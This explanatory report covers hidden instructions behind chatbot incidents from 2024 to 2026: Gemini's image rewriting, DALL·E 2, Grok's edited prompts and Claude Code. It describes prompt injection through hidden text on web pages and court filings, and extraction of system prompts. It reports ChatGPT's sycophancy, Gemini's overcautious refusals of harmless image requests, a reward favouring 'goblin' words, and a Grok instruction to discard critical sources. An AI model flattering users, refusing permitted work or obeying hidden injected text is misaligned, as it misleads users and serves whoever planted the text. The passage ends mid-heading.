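# Hidden Instructions Behind Public AI Chatbot Incidents, 2024 to 2026

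## How hidden instructions reach a chatbot's answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok consists of a large language model, which takes in text and continues it, and ordinary software that controls what text the model receives. The user's question is often a small part of that text. The rest comes from the company that built the model, the company that runs the product, and sometimes web pages that neither company wrote.

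A *hidden instruction* is any text, added at any stage, that steers the model's answer unseen by the user. The most familiar kind is the *system prompt*, text that the company places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Between 2024 and 2026, hidden instructions and unannounced changes shaped the pictures of people that Google's Gemini produced, the political answers of xAI's Grok and the flattery in OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also set limits on what WhatsApp's support chatbot was supposed to say about regulators.

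### From the screen to the model

A passenger opens a fictional airline's support chat and types, "You cancelled my flight this morning. What do you owe me?" Her question takes the same route it would in a real airline's chat.

The application supplies the start of the model's input before the user types anything. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts on users' behalf, distinguishes the user prompt, which a person types, from the system prompt, which is already in the application and persists across all conversations. An airline's system prompt might give the date, call for a polite tone and list the steps for looking up a booking. According to *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, every conversation in Claude's consumer apps starts with a system prompt that provides current information, such as details about the company's products, and encourages habits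 like discussing topics factually.

The airline probably rents its model from a provider that has its own rules. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call this arrangement a "prompt stack", with the provider's baseline on top, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. When layers conflict, the higher one is supposed to take precedence. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias arising from system prompts, notes that these overrides are largely invisible to users. Neumann and colleagues add that the companies in the stack do not fully see one another's constraints either, so a strange answer may also surprise the airline.

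Her question may also change before it reaches the model, through *prompt rewriting*, the automatic alteration of a user's request. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide for developers who use the company's Imagen image models, shows an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, becoming a paragraph of about 130 words that adds a white shirt, a bow tie and a dramatic shadow. The guide listed four model versions for which rewriting was on unless the developer switched it off. The system returned the rewritten text only when the original had fewer than 30 words, so for longer requests, developers could not see what the image model had received. The same step can add attributes to people, which caused the problem with Gemini. In the airline's chat, it might turn the passenger's question into the search query "refund policy cancelled flight",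 which favours the airline's rules over the law.

When a chatbot runs a search, software adds *retrieved text*, such as search results, posts or help pages, to the model's input. The company can add further instructions at this stage, such as which sources to prefer or how to treat a disputed claim. Turning search on can therefore change the hidden instructions as well as the facts available. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search off, but does not publish the versions used with search on.

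The retrieved pages can carry instructions of their own. A web page or document can contain text that the screen doesn't display but that software may still pass to a model. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) printed two versions of the same WhatsApp help page side by side, one as a person saw it and one as an AI received it, and the second had extra paragraphs addressed to the AI. Outsiders can hide text in the same way. *prompt injection*, a run of stories on the news site Techdirt (Masnick and Moody), relays a warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that a judge can miss white text on a white background in a court filing, while the text still reaches the tool that summarises the filing. Finding hidden text on a page therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot's operator wrote it. The source of WhatsApp's notes is clearer only because they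 were on the company's own pages and the company acknowledged them.

OWASP, a group that ranks software risks, used to list "system prompt leakage" among the dangers of language-model applications. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the group renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition of its list, to cover any text not meant for users that an attacker can read back.

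In this invented example, the model's input contains the date, the booking tool, the airline's help page and the passenger's question. The model might answer that she can choose a refund or another flight, that the airline should pay for meals during a long wait, that the law in some countries also grants a fixed sum in cash, and that she can complain to the aviation authority if the airline refuses. Adding the sentence "Do not raise compensation or outside complaint bodies unless the customer names them" to the system prompt reduces the answer to the refund, the other flight, the meals and a link to a form.

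Every statement in the shorter answer is true, and nothing in it shows that information was left out. A passenger who already knows about compensation can ask for it by name and get it, so the sentence does the most harm to passengers who know little about it.

### Prompt edits and training changes

The added sentence did not change the model, so deleting it would give the next passenger the fuller answer. *Post-training*, which is training after the first large training run, shapes a model's behavior by changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can cover accuracy, safety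 or whether users pressed thumbs-up. What the model learns this way is spread across its numerical parameters, so it can't be removed by deleting a line of text.

A company can therefore change a system prompt or restore the old wording in minutes, without building a new model. Undoing a training change takes longer because it requires either more training or a *rollback*, the return of a deployed system to an earlier version. OpenAI used both a prompt edit and a rollback in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT markedly prone to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours, even though a sound earlier version was available.

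Either sort of change can be a *silent change*, meaning that a company makes it to a deployed system without telling users. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A harmful instruction can be hard to discover even when it is easy to remove. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. One test showed a 3% drop only after engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines one at a time, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. Two unrelated faults, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded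 its earlier reasoning, had been degrading the product since March. All three problems looked like one vague decline to users, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from ordinary feedback.

The same kind of behaviour can come from a chatbot's prompt, its training, or both. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose system prompt called for playful language, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI says the prompt was part of the cause, but its staff also found a cause in training that the usage figures alone would not reveal. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. As goblin mentions increased under the Nerdy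 prompt, they increased at nearly the same rate without it. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. This is the company's own account, drawn from records that outsiders do not have.

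*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof that a chatbot's answers alone cannot show whether a preference comes from the model's training or from software between the model and the user. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it gives "complain" 40% and "wait" 60%, but the operator prefers 10% and 90%. The software can produce exactly those figures by multiplying the first probability by 0.25 and the second by 1.5. In general, if the model's probabilities are P and the operator wants Q, multiplying each word's probability by Q/P yields Q, provided the model gives some chance to every word that Q requires. A second company could train a model to produce Q without such software. The two systems would give answers with identical frequencies, so no number of answers would reveal which one used the software.

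The proof covers software that adjusts probabilities directly. Camargo extends it to hidden prompts and retrieved text by a looser analogy, since no one can write a sentence that produces any pattern of answers they like. The proof also assumes an observer who has only the output. Internal logs, or a clean copy of the model for comparison, can help distinguish between possible causes. The argument still largely holds for someone with only a screenshot, because odd output is evidence that something happened but weak evidence of the cause. When ChatGPT turned sycophantic, an OpenAI employee first attributed the change to the launch system message, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Days later the company attributed it to training, and the flattering replies were consistent with both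 explanations.

### Ordinary and sensitive instructions

Outsiders learn about hidden instructions from published and leaked prompts. A *published prompt* is a set of instructions that the company releases and says it uses. A *leaked prompt* is a set of hidden instructions that outsiders have recovered, usually from the model's own output, and it may be inaccurate. When users got xAI's Grok 4 Heavy to produce what looked like its system prompt, Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model might have searched the web and found the regular Grok 4's prompt.

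Most of this text is routine. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 prompts from 62 vendors by topic; 376 of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, 12% with formatting and style, and 5% with safety policy. These figures are rough because the sorting program put only 35 of 48 sample passages in the right category. The pattern nonetheless held in a comparison of published and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, and tool instructions made up most of the difference.

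Patsakis and colleagues caution, though, that word counts are a poor guide to consequences. The prompts for chat assistants in their collection averaged 5,630 words, while the airline's sentence has only thirteen.

An instruction is sensitive when it touches politics, identity, health, legal rights or the company's own interests, and users would want to know about it. Sensitive and routine instructions can appear in the same document. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared two published prompts and found new lines about brevity and office tools next to a rule against giving diet or exercise figures to anyone who shows signs of disordered eating. Another new line let Claude decline to give a one-word verdict on a contested public figure. A sentence stating that Donald Trump was president had been removed, apparently because the newer model's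 training data was recent enough to include the fact. That removal was routine, even though it concerned a politician. The rule on disordered eating is sensitive but quite possibly wise, so an instruction's sensitivity is a reason to ask about it but does not show that it was wrong.

### Four questions about accountability

Four questions apply to every incident:

1. Which instruction was in force when the answer appeared?
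2. Who put it there, and on whose authority?
3. Did the company tell users?
4. Who answered for it, and what then changed?

A leaked prompt can help with the first, though its accuracy may be in doubt. It seldom helps with the second, because a system prompt does not normally record who wrote or approved it. Companies differ widely on the third. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users want from system prompts, found that some providers advise developers to have their chatbots decline requests to reveal the instructions. The fourth usually depends on a *post-mortem*, a company's own written account of what went wrong and why.

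In its post-mortem on Claude Code, Anthropic quotes and dates the system prompt line that caused the problem. The company says it tested the line for weeks but does not identify who wrote or approved it. It mentions a notice inside the product for the earlier change to the default reasoning level, but none for the new prompt line. It gives the most detail about its response. Anthropic says it reset usage limits for all subscribers and built tools to make system prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every later change to Claude Code's system prompt.

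## Gemini's rewritten image requests, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot it had previously called Bard. Users could ask for pictures of people, which a separate image model, Imagen 2, generated. Three weeks later, Google turned off pictures of people because Gemini had been producing racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refusing requests for pictures of white people. The soldiers were probably diverse because software was adding words about ethnicity and gender to users' requests before Imagen 2 received them. Google did not mention any such step when it explained what had gone wrong.

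### From launch to pause to return

Complaints reached a critical point on Wednesday, February 21. Users had asked Gemini for pictures of a medieval British king or a German soldier of 1943 and posted the unlikely results on X. Others could not get a picture at all. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, the newsletter Stratechery had noticed that Gemini seemed to refuse every attempt to generate a white man.

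Conservatives took the pictures as proof that Google was biased against white people. House Republicans reposted the New York Post's cover story, and a US executive order later cited images of this kind. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, posted a cartoon that labelled his own company's path "Maximum truth-seeking" and that of Gemini and OpenAI "Woke Racist". Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) attributes a different objection to The Verge, that some of the pictures erased the history of race and gender discrimination. For example, a picture of a racially mixed German army in 1943 hides whom the Nazis excluded and killed.

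Google's communications staff replied that Wednesday that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, promised to keep the practice for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and to adjust it for historical ones. The pause followed on Thursday. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) lists Musk among the critics who had called the company "woke". Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologized on Friday, February 23, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

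Other executives added little about the cause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Barcelona that the tool was not "working the way we intended". PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* reported that he hoped to have it back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin: "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

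Six months later, in late August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. The company listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). It also told users that "you remain in control of the creative process", but did not say whether software would still alter their requests.

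### How added words could change a picture

If a user types "a German soldier in 1943", Gemini's chat model receives the request along with its hidden instructions and writes a new prompt for Imagen 2. If one instruction calls for a range of ethnicities and genders whenever people appear, the new prompt might read "a South Asian woman in German uniform, 1943". Imagen 2 receives only the new prompt, so it cannot distinguish the user's words from the added ones. The user sees the picture but not the new prompt, and may well conclude that the image model has no information about the German army.

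The evidence that Gemini worked this way comes from outside Google. One user on X claimed to have prompted Gemini to describe the process. Ars Technica reported that the system seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", and found the description consistent with how system prompts work. Gemini's description is weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible but false account of how it works. Platformer's writer also asked Gemini why chatbots alter requests and got what he called "a perfectly reasonable answer", which is weak evidence for the same reason.

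A screenshot on Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet memes, is stronger evidence. The user had asked for an image of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini declined, but offered a written description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The user hadn't asked about Gemini's instructions, so the request gave it no reason to invent an account of them. The reply suggests that the model's input contained text about ethnicity and gender, placed where the user's own words would be. However, this is a single screenshot, and chatbots do misreport what users have told them.

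Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* comes closer to a test. It reports that ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, produced historically accurate pictures. If the same model is accurate in one product and inaccurate in another, the errors probably come from what the second product does before image generation starts. The article describes using ImageFX as querying the model directly, but this is an overstatement because ImageFX may have had its own filters, and Google may have used differently adjusted copies of Imagen 2 in the two products.

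Prompt rewriting best fits all of this. Platformer stated it as fact and announced a podcast interview in which Hassabis would discuss why Gemini rewrites prompts. But the newsletter chose that wording, so the announcement does not count as confirmation from Google.

### Google's two faults

According to Raghavan, Google had "tuned" the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and to serve users all over the world. He said that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce exactly that.

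He then named two faults. The tuning meant to vary the people in Gemini's pictures made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, which produced the soldiers. The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a "partial explanation". It is partial largely because "tuning" could mean either post-training or editing an instruction.

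If Raghavan's post left out a rewriting instruction, someone had decided which attributes it would add and when, and Google could have quoted it, as Anthropic later quoted the line that harmed Claude Code. Raghavan did not say who made those decisions or whether anyone tried the instruction on a historical request before launch.

The users' account may be incomplete as well. Added terms explain why Gemini drew a South Asian soldier in German uniform, but they do not readily explain a refusal, since a rewritten request still produces a picture. Platformer blamed the refusals on rewriting too, but did not explain how rewriting would cause them. Raghavan's description of growing caution sounds more like a change in training or in a safety filter. If so, removing the added terms would not have stopped Gemini from refusing to draw a white veterinarian.

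The long pause is consistent with that reading, because a company can remove a sentence in minutes, but other explanations are possible. Without the added words, Imagen 2 might have gone back to producing stereotypes, which Google also did not want, and the company may have chosen to wait for Imagen 3.

Raghavan says the model became more cautious "over time," but not whether this happened before or after launch. The feature had been public for only three weeks. If the change came during that period, Google was altering a live product without announcing it. Otherwise, Google either missed the refusals in its own testing or accepted them. Outsiders can no longer learn much by testing the model, since Google Cloud scheduled the Imagen 2 generation of models for removal on September 24, 2025.

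### OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2

OpenAI did this before Google. It announced a change to its image generator DALL·E 2 on July 18, 2022, according to a company Twitter post reproduced by ForkLog. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a new technique, "applied at the system level", for requests that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what the technique was.

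Users of DALL-E 2 worked out from its images that the tool was adding words to their prompts. Signs in the images showed words such as "BLACK" and "FEMALE" that nobody had asked for. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the text is in the prompt (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022). The words on the signs were therefore good evidence that the same words were in the input.

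An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed this to New Scientist, saying that when a request described a generic person, the system added a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests. The public had an inference from pictures and a company statement that agreed with it, which is more than it ever got about Gemini, but it still did not have the instruction or the weights.

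OpenAI's rule, as the spokesperson described it, applies when a detail is missing from the request. A request for the American founding fathers does not mention race, so a rule based only on the wording would apply to it just as it would to a request for a firefighter. Such a rule would be expected to produce the first fault Raghavan described, though he did not say whether Gemini used one.

According to Ars Technica, OpenAI's early results were awkward too, but the company was small enough to escape much attention and refined its instructions over time. Platformer's writer noticed when DALL·E 3 came out that it also added gender and racial diversity to requests. Meta's image generator also drew criticism for depicting the founding fathers as racially diverse.

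### Should a company add the words?

A request for "a firefighter" doesn't specify age, sex or ethnicity, but the picture has to show all three. Brookings gives the example of a request for a banana, which an infinite number of pictures would satisfy. If the company adds nothing to the request, the training data determines the missing details.

Image models that rely on their training data to decide whom to depict often reproduce social biases. Early users of DALL·E 2 found that prompts for "CEOs" usually produced white men, while "angry man" produced Black men. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) notes that social biases have persisted across Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney. Its automated search also found readable prompts that skewed supposedly corrected models, with up to 76% of the people in images from one version of Stable Diffusion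 being male. Those models had looked balanced on prompts that researchers had chosen by hand. These findings support making some correction, but they also show that a correction that works on test prompts can fail on other wordings.

Having a worldwide audience only partly justifies varying the people in generated images. Platformer points out that the chatbot often does not know who is asking, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance that one picture will suit. That is sensible when the request is for a generic dog walker. But neither a sample of the world's population nor the patterns in an American data set would serve a user in Seoul well if they wanted a poster for a local school. Platformer suggested that chatbots could eventually learn each user's preferences, which would reduce the guessing but could also give people only what they already expect to see.

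The most concrete objection to the practice is that it falsifies history. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the extent of this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had been present. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures, with and without an added diversity instruction, and used a classifier to label the faces. They could not include Gemini because Google had disabled its generation of pictures of people.

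On average, the two instructions they tried cut factual accuracy by 11.03%. One of their measures counts how many of seven racial categories a picture correctly includes or leaves out. DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% on it without the instruction and about 56.5% with it, a fall from roughly four and a half categories to four. The starting score was already poor. It may also understate the damage, since DALL·E 3 rewrites requests by itself and the "without" condition was probably not free of added words. (The gender results deserve less trust: one row of figures is identical for the two models.)

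Defenders of the practice can blame a crude instruction, and the same experiment supports them. When Wan and colleagues supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia along with the diversity instruction, DALL·E 3's score rose to about 69%, higher than with no instruction. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, took a similar view of Gemini. He told Platformer that the problem was "solvable but it will be a lot of work", and guessed that Google's staff had lacked the resources to do it in the time available.

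Making the images historically accurate would not have resolved the complaint about unequal treatment. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini scolding users who requested images of white people while it "eagerly honored" requests for people of other races. Nobody at Google defended that. Raghavan wrote that the company did not want Gemini to refuse images of any particular group, and Platformer's writer interpreted the refusals as a bug. The remaining dispute is whether the unequal treatment was intentional, which cannot be determined from the images but might be from Google's internal records.

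Without notice, even a well-judged addition to a prompt leaves users believing that the picture answers the words they typed. A link under the picture could show them the full prompt without making everyone read a paragraph about camera angles and lighting each time they ask for a raccoon. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told New Scientist in 2022 that secrecy about such methods makes it hard for the public to assess a model's quality or its biases.

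Later work strengthened that objection by showing that rewriting can create the stereotypes companies once used it to reduce. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 requests in 15 languages to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They compared how the rewriters changed a plain request, such as "a living room", with how they changed the same request set in a named country. Requests set in the United States stayed closest to the plain version. For non-Western countries, and for places where English is not the main language, the rewriters made larger changes and used the same few stereotyped terms across unrelated subjects.

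To test whether the added text was responsible for the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten requests to two image models that have no rewriter. The stereotyping appeared when the models received the rewritten text. The test used only English requests and the output of OpenAI's rewriter, so it does not prove the same of Google's, but it does undercut the idea that removing any mention of diversity makes a rewriter neutral. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025), a study of demographic bias, reproduces the default instructions from two newer image models. One set calls for "detailed visual descriptions" and the other for details such as colour, shape and spatial relationships. These instructions look harmless and do not mention ethnicity or gender, yet a language model told to add visual detail to "a nurse" has to make up a person's appearance.

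### What Google discloses now

Google's developer documentation now openly describes a prompt rewriter, which Raghavan's post did not. According to Google Cloud's guide, the rewriter adds detail to prompts to produce better images, and quality may suffer if developers switch it off. The guide does not mention ethnicity or gender. In its example, one request for two images produces two different rewritten prompts, each returned with its own image. In Google's web console, developers can also request a rewritten prompt and edit it before generating an image.

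Even with the 30-word limit, developers can see the rewritten text in many of the cases that matter, because short requests leave the most for the software to fill in. But a developer who carefully describes everyone in a scene at length cannot check whether the rewriter kept those details. Urman and colleagues could study Imagen 4 because their requests were short enough for Google's system to return the rewritten text. They chose their three systems because each disclosed this text, so their audit would have excluded a system that did not.

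All of this is for developers. Urman and colleagues found that developers can see rewritten prompts through programming interfaces, but users of the ordinary websites cannot see them and typically cannot switch rewriting off. The people who posted pictures of British kings in 2024 were using the consumer app.

Google has been retiring the Imagen models that the documentation also describes. The company announced the end of Imagen 4 on June 15, 2026, according to a copy of its change log at Tech Dev Notes (2026), and Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* says that all Imagen models would shut down as early as August 17. Their replacements are Gemini models that generate images themselves. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, these models reason before producing the final picture, and developers cannot turn this off. Developers can choose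 to have the reasoning returned to them, and Google charges them for it whether or not they do. The reasoning is useful, but it differs from a rewritten prompt, which was the exact text that the image model received.

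## Grok's edited instructions, February and May 2025

Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were able to read the instruction behind a slanted answer, whereas Google never showed the public what its software added to requests for pictures. In February 2025, Grok users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder confirmed that an employee had added it. In May, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, television or dogs. xAI confirmed that someone had edited the instructions again but did not release the text. Both times, the company said it had not approved the edit.

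### The rule in the search prompt

Grok 3 was less than a week old when the February edit became public. Musk had advertised the model as "maximally truth-seeking", and users tested this by asking about Musk. Grok told some of them that Musk or Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), staff quickly added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once they found the cause.

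In *Grok Grok* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to a line that was in the prompt on February 21 but not on February 20. The patch was crude, since it blocked the exact question that was going viral but failed on slight variations of it. Other companies also patch prompts this way. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, in which he found many "hotfixes", short passages that deal with problems discovered after release.

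Grok was also naming its owner, Elon Musk, when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, his social network. On February 23, a user who posts as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of an instruction that read "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In the post, which MacRumors (2025) reproduced, Walls said the line was in "the Grok prompt that returns search results".

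Because of that location, the line applied to the text Grok retrieved when it ran a search. It required Grok to discard results because of what they concluded, however reliable they were. If a search returned ten articles and six said that Musk spread misinformation, Grok was supposed to answer from the other four, and the user would get a normal-looking answer with no sign that six articles were missing. Someone who chatted with search off might never have received an answer that the line affected.

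Users could see the instruction because Grok 3 displayed its reasoning when they switched on a setting called "Think". The instruction was in the model's input, and the model repeated it while working out which sources to use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025), quoting Business Insider, reports that Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title of biggest spreader. The rule could exclude articles from the evidence without removing what the model had learned about Musk in training.

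A model's displayed reasoning can misstate what the model received, so screenshots alone would have left some doubt. Babuschkin confirmed the change the same day, which removed most of that doubt, and he did not dispute the wording in the posts that the press quoted. He wrote that xAI "immediately reverted" the line once people pointed it out. By February 25, MacRumors found that Grok appeared to be mentioning Musk and Trump again. xAI did not say when the line was added, but it can't have affected Grok 3 for much more than a few days.

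Babuschkin wrote in several posts on X that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In the longest post, which The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes, he added that "Elon was not involved at any point". xAI did not name the employee. A recovered text and the company's confirmation support the wording of the instruction, but the account of who wrote it and why comes only from the company.

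### South Africa in unrelated answers

On Wednesday, May 14, Grok brought up South Africa in replies to X users who had tagged it with unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure for his season and then discussed attacks on white farmers and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*. Another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that Grok's reply began with HBO but quickly moved to South Africa.

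"White genocide" here means the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an organised campaign of killing. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed it. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has promoted it for years, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Grok mostly presented the claim as a matter of debate. Its reply about Henderson mentioned that official data treat farm murders as part of broader crime, and that mainstream analyses found no conclusive evidence of genocide. The replies were strange because the users had asked about something else.

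*Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that CNBC was able to reproduce the replies from several accounts. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from the Westminster dog show, asked "is this true?", and received an answer that began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them then disappeared from X. Outsiders have only screenshots and quotations in the press, which are enough to show what happened but not to count how many people received such replies or how many of the replies endorsed the claim.

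Before xAI explained the incident, several researchers inferred that someone had probably edited the prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. He thought xAI was simply putting text about white genocide in front of whatever people sent to Grok. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output normally varies. In an Associated Press story that Newsday (2025) carried, she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that triggered it too often.

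Her own exchange supports this. "Is this true?" makes little sense as a question about a dog, but if a model's input also contained a passage about white genocide, the model could easily interpret "this" as the claim in that passage. Gemini had apparently made a similar mistake in 2024, when it attributed a mention of "diverse ethnicities and genders" to a user.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but gave 404 Media two other possibilities. xAI might have trained the model further on new examples, and the model might have generalised far too widely from them. Or someone might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a demonstration version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Either would make a model keep returning to one subject, as Grok did, but neither fits the timing as well as a system prompt edit, since the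 behaviour started and stopped within a day.

Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* reports that researchers who later tested the prompt explanation got similar replies by placing a short instruction before their questions. The instruction told the model to treat the claims as true and to cite "Kill the Boer". A sentence or two would therefore have been enough to cause the episode, though the test does not show that xAI's prompt contained those sentences.

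### xAI's statement and promises

xAI replied late on Thursday, May 15, nearly two days after the edit. By then, Platformer notes, it had been ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. VentureBeat printed the statement in full. It says that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies and values. It had also circumvented the existing code review process for prompts. xAI announced three measures:

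1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change and comment on it.
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The company kept its first promise in form. Its GitHub page, now headed SpaceXAI, still offered a public collection of Grok prompts in August 2026. But within two months of making the promise, Grok's antisemitic posts had raised the question of whether the collection matched the prompts Grok was running.

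xAI's statement establishes fairly well that an instruction was edited. Guzdial and Golbeck had already inferred this from the replies, and xAI then said the same, even though the admission was embarrassing. xAI is the only source for when the edit was made and for the claim that it bypassed review. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company also said it had reversed the change, which fits with the replies stopping.

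xAI did not quote the line or say who wrote it. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. The wording was still unknown in June, according to Talking Points Memo. It would have answered a question of some importance, namely whether the author wanted Grok to promote the claim or only to give a set reply when somebody raised it. Golbeck's theory of a misfire fits the second possibility, and so does xAI's phrase "a specific response on a political topic". An author with that aim would have expected hardly anyone to notice.

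The missing text also leaves a related incident unexplained. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that "mainstream" sources might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this was a side effect of the May 14 edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the replies about South Africa appeared to have stopped by then. The approved prompts that xAI put on GitHub that Thursday also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which could have encouraged the Holocaust answer without any unauthorised edit. When The Decoder reported the answer, xAI had not said whether the edit or the approved prompts caused it.

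### What Grok said about its orders

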